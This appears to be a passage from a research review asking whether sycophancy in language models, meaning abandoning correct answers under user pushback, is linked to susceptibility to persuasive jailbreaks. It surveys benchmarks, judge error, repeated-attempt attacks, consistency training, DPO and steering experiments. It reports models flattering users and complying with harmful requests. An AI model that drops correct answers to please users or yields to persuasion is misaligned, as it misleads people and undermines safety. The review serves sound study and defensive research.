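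The stricter measure also changes the order of the models. Gemma is now by far the firmest of the three, and the order matches their flip rates on DuET-PD's safety questions (27%, 67% and 94%). Gemma was the clearest exception to the link between facts and safety in DuET-PD, but it is not an exception on this measure. Three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence for a link. But it does suggest that Gemma looked weak on facts partly because DuET-PD counted its low-confidence answers.

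Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separate ignorance from what they call true sycophancy. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged each answer in four ways without suggesting a different one. Every trial falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the first answer was right and whether the model changed it. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

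| Share of trials (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, kept | 24.5 | 40.8 | 60.5 |
| Right, changed ("true sycophancy") | 23.4 | 22.9 | 16.5 |
| Wrong, kept | 11.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Wrong, changed ("uninformed deference") | 41.2 | 26.9 | 14.7 |
| Flip rate (average over languages) | 48.6 | 35.3 | 21.4 |

Llama and Qwen abandoned a right answer in almost the same share of trials. Their flip rates differ by 13 points because Llama started with fewer right answers. A looser measure that counts every change would put Llama at 65% and Qwen at 50%, but most of Llama's changes would be cases where it did not know the answer. The label "uninformed deference" is a little harsh for these cases, because the user never named an alternative and some of the changes must have been to the right answer.

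Lack of knowledge does not fully explain these results. On TruthfulQA, Qwen gave up 64% of its right answers in English, its most accurate language, but 10% in Japanese, its least accurate. So even without considering jailbreaks, a model's flip rate in one language may be a poor guide to its flip rate in another.

### When changing an answer is reasonable

Flip rates also rest on the idea that the user's objection contains no information. Usually it contains a little. People object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so an objection should lower a model's confidence somewhat. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

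new odds = old odds × (how often users object to wrong answers ÷ how often they object to right ones)⁻¹

Whether an objection justifies a flip depends on how sure the model was of its answer. Suppose users object three times as often when the answer is wrong. If a model is 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. An objection lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%, so the model should keep its answer. If the model is only 60% sure, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and fall to 0.5 to 1, or 33%, so it should switch.

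*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. It uses Bayes' rule to judge changes in belief, not to describe how models work, and acknowledges that the quantities involved are usually unknown. *BASIL* (2025) turns the idea into measures that do not need a known right answer. It finds that sycophancy tends to increase error in models that already react too strongly to evidence.

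Models move more when they are unsure. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral questions 21 times to see how settled its verdict was. When a user stated a mild contrary opinion, the verdict moved about 40 percentage points more on questions where the model's answers had been split than on those where it had always given the same answer. But there were so many settled questions that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the most easily moved models. Uncertainty can therefore excuse some of the flips in a typical test, but evidently not all of them.

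One remedy is to measure bad changes and good ones separately. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measures the share of initially right answers that a model abandons and the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after seeing evidence. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1% of its right answers under unsupported pressure and corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones when given a reference note. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% and corrected 60.7%. A single rate of change would hide that Llama is slightly better at accepting evidence but far worse at resisting pressure. All four models in the study made fewer corrections when the user presented the same note as a personal claim, a drop that simple deference to users would not explain. Qwen's correction rate fell to 40.0%.

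Jailbreak tests rarely make a similar allowance for a user's job or purpose, because the judge generally compares the reply with the original harmful request. If the user in the earlier example really had his neighbour's permission, helping him into the account would be much less of a failure, but it would still count as a successful attack in an ordinary ASR.

### Two faults in SycEval

Small changes in the wording of a test's objections can affect the results as much as the choice of model. SycEval, the benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, reports that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer (61.75% on the mathematics questions) than when it comes after (56.52%). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* tested whether timing was responsible for the difference.

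At the two weakest of SycEval's four objection strengths, the early objection names a different answer, while the late one only says that the model is wrong. The auditors wrote a late objection that also names an answer and tested it in five combinations of model and question format. Replies adopted the user's position 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the late objection named an answer. When both objections named one, the models gave way less to the early objection in three of the five tests, whereas SycEval found that they gave way more to it.

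The other fault concerns SycEval's instruction to give a short answer, which it includes so that a program can grade the replies. In a multiple-choice test of the same idea, moving such an instruction from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. Neither shift is reliable on its own, but the difference between the models is statistically significant (p = 0.006).

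The placement of that instruction is the more worrying of the two for a correlation across models. A change in wording that raised every model's flip rate by the same amount would not affect the correlation, but one that raises some models' rates and lowers others' can change their order. Naming an answer also matters for the comparison with jailbreaks. A persuasive jailbreak always makes clear what the user wants, whereas "Are you sure?" does not, so a flip rate based on bare doubt may reflect a different kind of pressure.

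### One objection or a long campaign

Most flip rates come from one objection or a short script, while attackers can keep going and adapt to what the model says. The simulated user in Tang and colleagues' SPINE can do the same, reading each reply and choosing among 24 tactics for its next message. Within five turns, it got DeepSeek V4 Pro to endorse 50% of the false claims, compared with 20% for a fixed script from an older benchmark. After 25 turns, DeepSeek's rate was 92%, but it was 75% when a weaker model played the user. The score therefore also depends on how capable the simulated user is.

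The rate also depends on how long the conversation lasts. The table shows the percentage of claims that each commercial model had endorsed by each point in the conversation.

| Model | Facts: 5 turns | Facts: 10 turns | Facts: 25 turns | Stereotypes: 5 turns | Stereotypes: 10 turns | Stereotypes: 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
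| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A flip rate from a single objection and an attack success rate from a 25-turn attack hardly measure the same thing, because results depend on the number of turns. On facts, the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek is 1 point after five turns, 17 points after ten and 5 points after 25. GPT-5.6 Terra looks immune to pressure about stereotypes after five turns, but after 25 it has given in on a fifth of them. No particular number of turns is correct.

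*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) aims for more ordinary conversations. A simulated user sends five messages, following a plan but reacting to the replies. In one example, a manager angry about a missed deadline wants the chatbot to agree that a colleague delayed the work on purpose. A judge scores each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for whether the chatbot acknowledged the user's stated feelings. SycEval's successors have sometimes counted such sympathy as caving, which would penalise a model that says it understands the manager's frustration but maintains that nothing proves the colleague acted on purpose.

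Across eight recent models, failure rates in the 390 sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 and 27.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight failed roughly half the time or more. The most common fault, and the one closest to capitulation, was abandoning a supported position without new evidence, which occurred in 33% of conversations on average. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-reply test would have missed nearly all of them. No model failed by refusing to accept valid new evidence.

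These rates are probably higher than users would see in practice, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. That model was also one of the eight tested, so its rate of 42.3% may be too high relative to the others.

They then added a system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first. Gemini's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. The prompt also led to a colder manner, and in the 110 scenarios designed to test sympathy, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For anyone correlating sycophancy with jailbreaks, the more important result is that one paragraph of instructions shrank the gap between the two models from 37 points to about 4.

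Jailbreak studies have a further advantage over most flip-rate studies, which is that the attacker often gets many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A model might give in 5% of the time both to a single objection and to a single persuasive request. If testers raise one objection per question but make 20 attempts per harmful request, the model's flip rate will be 5% and its ASR 64%.

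Retries raise attack success rates even without a jailbreak. Llama 2 7B fulfilled none of 50 plain requests when Nguyen and colleagues made each one once. When they repeated each request 100 times, the same scoring procedure found at least one harmful answer for half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model 160 plain requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more varied, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Persuasion studies also need a comparison with repeated plain requests, because trying 40 techniques on a request means making 40 attempts.

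### Who decides that the model gave in

A program can check which letter a model picks on a multiple-choice test, but help with a harmful request usually comes as free text, which a judge has to assess.

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight kinds of attack, including persuasion, in three ways. A keyword check counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. A classifier trained on human preferences estimated how risky the reply was. The language model Qwen3-30B judged whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for persuasion, based on the best of five attempts for each request.

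| Scoring procedure | Llama 2 7B (%) | Vicuna-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 26 | 92 | 68 | 62.0 |
| Trained classifier | 0 | 18 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 22 | 100 | 36 | 52.7 |

The average attack success rate is 52.7% by one procedure and 6.7% by another, and persuasion is the most successful of the eight attacks only when Qwen3-30B is the judge. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts, which may have biased it towards calling them successful. Nobody systematically checked a sample of these verdicts against human ones, so it is hard to know which figure is more accurate.

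The order of the three models is nevertheless the same in every row and when averaged over all eight attacks. Helm and colleagues saw something similar with 79 models. Their keyword check was more lenient than GPT-4o-mini as a judge, but the two rankings of models correlated at 0.87. This supports using rank correlations, which ignore the level of the scores. ASRs from different papers are still unsafe to combine, because one paper's keyword check can make its models look far more vulnerable than another paper's stricter judge would.

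A judge can also disturb the ranking if it makes different mistakes about different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

measured ASR = (share of real successes the judge catches × true ASR) + (share of failures it mistakes for successes × (1 − true ASR))

Suppose two models both have a true ASR of 50%. For the first, the judge correctly flags 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives a measured ASR of 60%. For the second, it correctly flags 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, but their measured ASRs differ by 14 points.

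Such mistakes are common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers agreed with an automatic judge on 1,437 of the 6,642 replies it had marked as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. The test was unusually hard because it left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But attacks that make thousands of attempts produce this kind of doubtful reply, and one false alarm per request is enough for an attack to be counted as successful.

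Free-text tests of sycophancy have the same problem. Pulipaka and colleagues reran SycEval's procedure on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, then had two models grade the same answers. GPT-4o reported 93 changes between right and wrong, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reported 40. They agreed on only 29. The researchers read the 20 of Gemini's 40 cases that the FIGS judge had cleared, and found that Luna had properly corrected a mistake in nine and only reworded a correct answer in the other 11.

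### Ceilings, floors and filters

On easy facts, the flip rates of current models are all so close to zero that they could hardly correlate with anything. The persuasion attack in the table above succeeded on every request with Vicuna, so its success rate could not be any higher for a more susceptible model. Models near either limit may therefore differ in susceptibility without the data showing it.

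The floor has another drawback. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that the usual scales treat zero as the best score and go no lower. They do not distinguish a model that weighs objections sensibly from one that has begun to contradict its users by reflex. If developers overcorrect for sycophancy, the model will still score well on flip rate.

Filters affect only the jailbreak results. Companies often run separate software that screens requests and replies, and Helm and colleagues counted a block by the provider as a refusal. That is sensible for judging how safe a product is, but it is a weaker measure of whether the model itself can be persuaded. A question about the Berlin Wall is unlikely to set off a filter, so a very easily persuaded model behind a good filter could have a high flip rate and a low ASR. Open models that researchers run themselves normally have no such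 protection, so a sample that mixes open and commercial models may show a weaker correlation than either type would alone. Commercial models can also be difficult to test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left them out partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

### How noise hides a link

Wording, scoring and chance all add noise to both measures, and noise weakens correlations. How much depends on each test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between models. A common estimate is the correlation between two runs of the test. If the errors in the two tests are independent,

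observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.7 and both tests have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.42. By the earlier formula for statistical power, a study needs about 13 independent models to detect a correlation of 0.7 and about 42 to detect one of 0.42, so a study with 20 models could easily miss a strong link.

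A reliability of 0.6 is not especially pessimistic. Huang and Zhang collected the models' second answers in three formats: free text, yes or no, and a choice between two options. When the user stated an opinion, model rankings correlated at 0.78 to 0.93 between formats. When the user only challenged the answer, the correlations were 0.30 to 0.63. These were moral questions, and factual ones might give steadier results. But the bare challenge is the classic test of capitulation, and its results depended most on the format.

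Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, if they know them, but it is better to reduce the noise. Doubling the number of comparable questions in a test raises its reliability from 0.6 to 0.75, and doing so for both tests would raise the observed correlation from 0.42 to about 0.53. More questions in the same format will not reduce errors caused by the format, so some of the new questions should use different wording and ways of answering.

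### How a shared judge can create one

The formula assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. But if one judge scores both tests, as in the Gemini audit, it may misread a model in the same way on both. For example, it could mistake a chatbot's habit of qualifying everything for giving in on facts in one test and for partly helping with harmful requests in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

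Suppose that flip rates and ASRs are truly unrelated, and that the judge adds the same error to both of a model's scores. If both tests have the same spread of true scores, the correlation it creates is

variance of the judge's error ÷ (variance of the true scores + variance of the judge's error)

If the standard deviation is 12 points for the true scores and 8 points for the judge's error, this gives 64 ÷ (144 + 64) = 0.31. Ability alone would produce a correlation about that large between sycophancy and jailbreaks in Ren and colleagues' chat models.

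Judge error can also bias the two rates in opposite directions. The judge may count an apologetic opening as a concession when the subject is a fact and as a refusal when the request is harmful. It would then overstate the model's flip rate and understate its ASR. With the same figures, this would produce a correlation of −0.31 even if the true rates were uncorrelated.

Using different judges for the two tests reduces the problem, although two language models can share a bias. Scoring the factual answers by exact match removes the need for a judge on that test. For the harmful requests, comparing the judge's scores with human labels on a sample of replies from every model would show whether the judge scores some models more harshly than others.

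## Whether reducing one failure reduces the other

An experiment that changes a single model avoids most of the problems with correlations across models, because the versions before and after have the same size, the same developer and nearly the same knowledge. If one cause produces both failures, training against one should also reduce the other. A simple measure of this is

transfer = fall in the untrained failure ÷ fall in the trained failure

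Suppose training on trivia lowers a model's flip rate from 40% to 10%, and its ASR under persuasion falls from 50% to 35%. The transfer is the drop in ASR divided by the drop in flip rate, or 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. But almost any extra training can change how often a model refuses, so researchers also need a copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text. If that copy's ASR fell to 45%, only 10 of the 15 points would be due to the trivia training, and the transfer would be 0.33.

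### Consistency training

Irpan and colleagues attribute both failures to irrelevant cues in the prompt. They used two methods to train models to respond to prompts with such cues as they would if the cues were absent.

For output-based training, the researchers first recorded the model's answer to a plain prompt. They then added a cue to the prompt, either a user's preference for a wrong option or jailbreak text, and fine-tuned the model to still give the recorded answer. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused without the jailbreak text but fulfilled with it, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

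Activation-based training works on the model's internal activity while it reads the prompt, and uses no answers. It minimises

loss = average of ‖activity with the cue − original activity without it‖²

The average runs over all the model's layers and over the stretch of text that both prompts share at the end.

The table shows the results for two of the five models. The sycophancy column and the other two columns come from separately trained copies. Each of the last two columns averages results from two test sets.

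| Model and training | Avoided the suggested wrong answer (%) | Jailbreak ASR (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 86.0 | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-based | 89.2 | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation-based | 86.7 | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 67.8 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, output-based | 79.5 | 14.7 | 91.2 |
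| Gemma 3 27B, activation-based | 80.1 | 47.5 | 97.1 |

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but output-based training was far better against jailbreaks. On ClearHarm, one of the two jailbreak sets, it cut the attack success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. The test used harmless requests that look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer of these refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable training examples would reduce them.

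If irrelevant cues worked the same way in both failures, we might expect the two methods to compare similarly on both. The difference could mean that the mechanisms differ, but a simpler explanation is that activation-based training compares only the shared ending of the two prompts, which is short when the jailbreak text comes last.

Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. DPO cut Gemini's average jailbreak ASR to 5.8%, but training the same model with DPO on the sycophancy data lowered the share of suggested wrong answers it avoided from 86.0% to 73.0%.

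These results are not evidence that reducing one failure reduces the other, because the researchers trained each copy of the model on examples of the same failure they then tested it for. The same training method can reduce two failures even if they are unrelated. Neither the paper nor its appendix tests a sycophancy-trained copy on jailbreaks or a jailbreak-trained copy on sycophancy. The sycophancy test also doesn't measure capitulation, since the user gives an opinion along with the question and the model has no earlier answer to abandon.

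### Testing each kind of training on the other failure

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the cross-test on Gemma 3 27B in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained one copy of the model only on sycophancy, using a variant of activation-based training, and another only on jailbreaks, using output-based training.

The copy trained against sycophancy became much less sycophantic, but its attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm barely changed, from 49% to 47%. This suggests that sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks are separate weaknesses. However, the test used fewer than 200 requests, too few to rule out a true drop of around 10 percentage points.

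The jailbreak-trained copy's ASR did not fall (49% before, 51% after), yet its sycophancy reportedly dropped to 0.42 of the original level. If that is right, the training affected sycophancy without reducing the jailbreak vulnerability it was meant to fix.

The 0.42 needs checking because the published cross-test appears to mix rates with ratios. It lists a ratio of 0.04 for the sycophancy-trained copy, but in the detailed results for the same model and method, the sycophancy rate fell from 0.267 before training to 0.039 after, a ratio of 0.15. The 0.04 therefore looks like a rate entered in a column of ratios. If the 0.42 is also a rate, jailbreak training made the model more sycophantic, raising the rate from 0.267 to 0.42.

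In another experiment, which is closer to capitulation, a user rejected the model's answers for up to 20 turns without giving a reason. Gautam and colleagues trained a copy of the model to respond as calmly as it would to a fresh question, then tested it on ClearHarm. They report in the main text that its ASR rose from 49% to 87%, but in the appendix they report that its refusal rate rose from 49% to 87%, which contradicts the main text.

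The appendix also includes a control that most of this research lacks, a copy of the model trained on ordinary instructions. That copy refused 65% of the harmful requests, so general training would account for 16 of the 38 points gained. If the appendix is correct, the other 22 points are some of the best evidence that training a model to withstand pushback strengthens its refusals. But the main text contradicts the appendix, implying that the same training made the model much more dangerous.

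### Retraining Llama on facts and safety together

Tan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to retrain Llama-3.1-8B, the model that gave way most often in their quiz on facts and safety. Each conversation had three turns, and each turn produced two pairs of responses, one for the reply and one for the answer the model chose afterwards. GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred replies. The resist-only data rewarded the model for rebutting misleading arguments and keeping its correct answer. The balanced data also rewarded it for accepting valid corrections.

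They tested each version on questions held out from training. They also prompted the untrained model to be cautious and critical. The table shows how often each version gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones after three turns.

| Version | Facts: flip rate (%) | Facts: corrections accepted (%) | Safety: flip rate (%) | Safety: corrections accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.65 | 98.74 | 94.16 | 71.65 |
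| Cautious prompt | 94.77 | 98.60 | 81.05 | 87.34 |
| Resist-only training | 6.57 | 14.35 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Balanced training | 73.54 | 89.44 | 13.98 | 70.33 |

Resist-only training nearly eliminated flips in both domains, but the model also rejected most valid corrections. It had largely learned to ignore the user's arguments, which would lower both flip rates whether or not they had a common cause.

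Balanced training cut the safety flip rate by 80 points but the factual flip rate by only 23, even though the training data covered both domains and used the same appeals in each. A developer who saw only the safety result would have badly overestimated how well the model resisted pressure on factual questions.

The uneven result does not show that the weaknesses are separate. To resist bad arguments and still accept good ones, a model has to know which answer is right. After balanced training, Llama's first answer was the safe option on 89% of the safety questions, up from 72%, but its first answers to factual questions stayed at about 37% accuracy. Safe options probably have enough in common that a model can learn to recognize them from other questions, whereas knowing a fact about physics doesn't help with a question about law. Many of the remaining flips on factual questions may therefore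 reflect ignorance more than a readiness to give in.

Like the consistency experiments, the retraining does not directly test transfer between facts and safety, because the training data included both. Tan and colleagues could have trained one copy of the model on facts alone and another on safety alone, then tested each on both.

### Making a model more sycophantic

Researchers can also increase sycophancy and check whether refusals weaken. Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5 models, which they trained on sycophantic answers.

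The researchers limited how much sycophancy some copies of the model learned by adding sycophantic activity to them during training. If producing the training answers takes ten units of this activity and the researchers supply four, the model has to learn only about six. When they stop adding the activity, the model is less sycophantic than a copy trained normally.

The table shows how often each version refused the same 296 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with a passage of social pressure added.

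| Model | Original: plain (%) | Original: pressured (%) | Ordinary training: plain (%) | Ordinary training: pressured (%) | Training with added activity: plain (%) | Training with added activity: pressured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 41.9 | 65.2 | 41.9 | 57.4 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| 9B | 87.2 | 90.9 | 78.4 | 65.5 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| 35B | 88.9 | 91.9 | 80.4 | 64.2 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

Social pressure made all three original models refuse more often, perhaps because a plea not to refuse makes a request look suspicious. After ordinary training on sycophantic answers, the same pressure made the two larger models refuse less often, by 13 and 16 points. The training thus seems to have made these two models vulnerable to social pressure.

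In the largest model, adding the activity cut sycophancy by about 60 points compared with ordinary training, from 86% to 26.5%. The share of requests the model failed to refuse fell by 5.4 points for plain requests and 26.4 points for requests that came with pressure. Dividing these drops by the drop in sycophancy gives a rough transfer of 0.09 for plain requests and 0.44 for pressured ones.

Both trained versions of the largest model refused 235 of the requests in plain form, and limiting the comparison to these gives a closer match to the flip rate. Under pressure, the version with ordinary training gave harmful help on 54 of them where the other version did not, and the reverse never happened.

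This is the strongest evidence of transfer so far, but it has gaps. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and Wang and colleagues did not check for this by training a copy of the model on the same number of independent, non-sycophantic answers. Harmful requests were also one of the seven kinds of prompt they used to identify sycophantic activity and score sycophancy, so the two measures overlap.

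The effect on plain requests is also erratic. In the smallest model, the first setting lowered refusals, while a revised setting at twice the strength raised them by 33.8 points compared with ordinary training. Adding activity in random directions sometimes improved refusals of plain requests as much as adding sycophantic activity did. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions for pressured requests, and they describe the settings that gave the best results as exploratory.

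### Giving models agreeable characters

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tests agreeableness more directly by assigning it. Thirteen small open models played 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated how agreeable each character was on a 40-item personality questionnaire. Each character then responded to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement.

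Nine of the 13 models agreed with the user more often when playing more agreeable characters. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested. Each data point is a character, so the correlations measure how a model's behavior changes with its role and can't be used to rank models by sycophancy.

In the same nine models, playing a character lowered sycophancy on average. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% for sycophancy with no character and averaged 5% across the 275 characters. The characters also differed in occupation, background and manner of speaking, so agreeableness may not be the only thing that changed the scores.

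Shah and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their study supports only the first half of the shared-weakness argument, and only for opinions rather than facts. They cite earlier research in which villainous characters raised harmful output by 62%. Villains are presumably not very agreeable, which suggests that making a character less agreeable could reduce sycophancy but increase harmful output.

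### Steering and internal directions

Steering offers another test, without any retraining. If steering towards sycophancy weakens refusals, one possible reason is that the two directions overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between the sycophancy direction s and the refusal direction r:

cos θ = (s · r) ÷ (‖s‖ × ‖r‖)

A cosine of 0 means that the sycophancy and refusal directions don't overlap, and −1 means that they are exactly opposed. If the cosine is −0.3, steering the model ten units towards sycophancy also moves it three units away from refusal. Two random directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a value of −0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

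*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering a model systematically raises attack success rates when the steering direction points away from refusal. In the paper's examples, two kinds of jailbreak became more effective when the researchers also steered the model towards sycophancy. These examples don't show how common the effect is, and neither jailbreak relied on ordinary persuasion.

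Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied the refusal and sycophancy directions in Qwen2.5-7B, but tested each only on its own behaviour. After they disabled connections that support refusal, restoring the model's activity along the refusal direction alone recovered 94.2% of the lost signal. The sycophancy direction explained much less. Replacing activity along that direction with activity from a non-sycophantic run removed 29.7% of the effect of sycophantic instructions, while replacing all the other activity at the same layer removed 48.5%. Finding a low cosine between the two directions would therefore leave most of what drives sycophancy unexamined.

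Two directions can also have similar effects without overlapping much. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions taken from critical and conformist roles and measured how much the models' preference for the agreeing answer changed. Aamir and Bin Adil report that directions associated with doubt and scrutiny achieve 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that targeted steering achieves, although they are largely independent of the sycophancy direction. Researchers therefore have to measure refusals to find out whether reducing sycophancy strengthens them, because they cannot infer this from the geometry alone.

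Capitulation may be harder to steer than other kinds of sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for it in the two small models they studied. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) had more success by steering attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. It measured sycophancy by the flip rate, so its method is a natural starting point for testing whether reducing capitulation also reduces jailbreaks. No published study appears to have lowered a model's flip rate, by steering or training, and then measured whether persuasive jailbreaks worked less often. No study appears to have tested the reverse either, by training a model only against persuasive jailbreaks and then measuring its flip rate.
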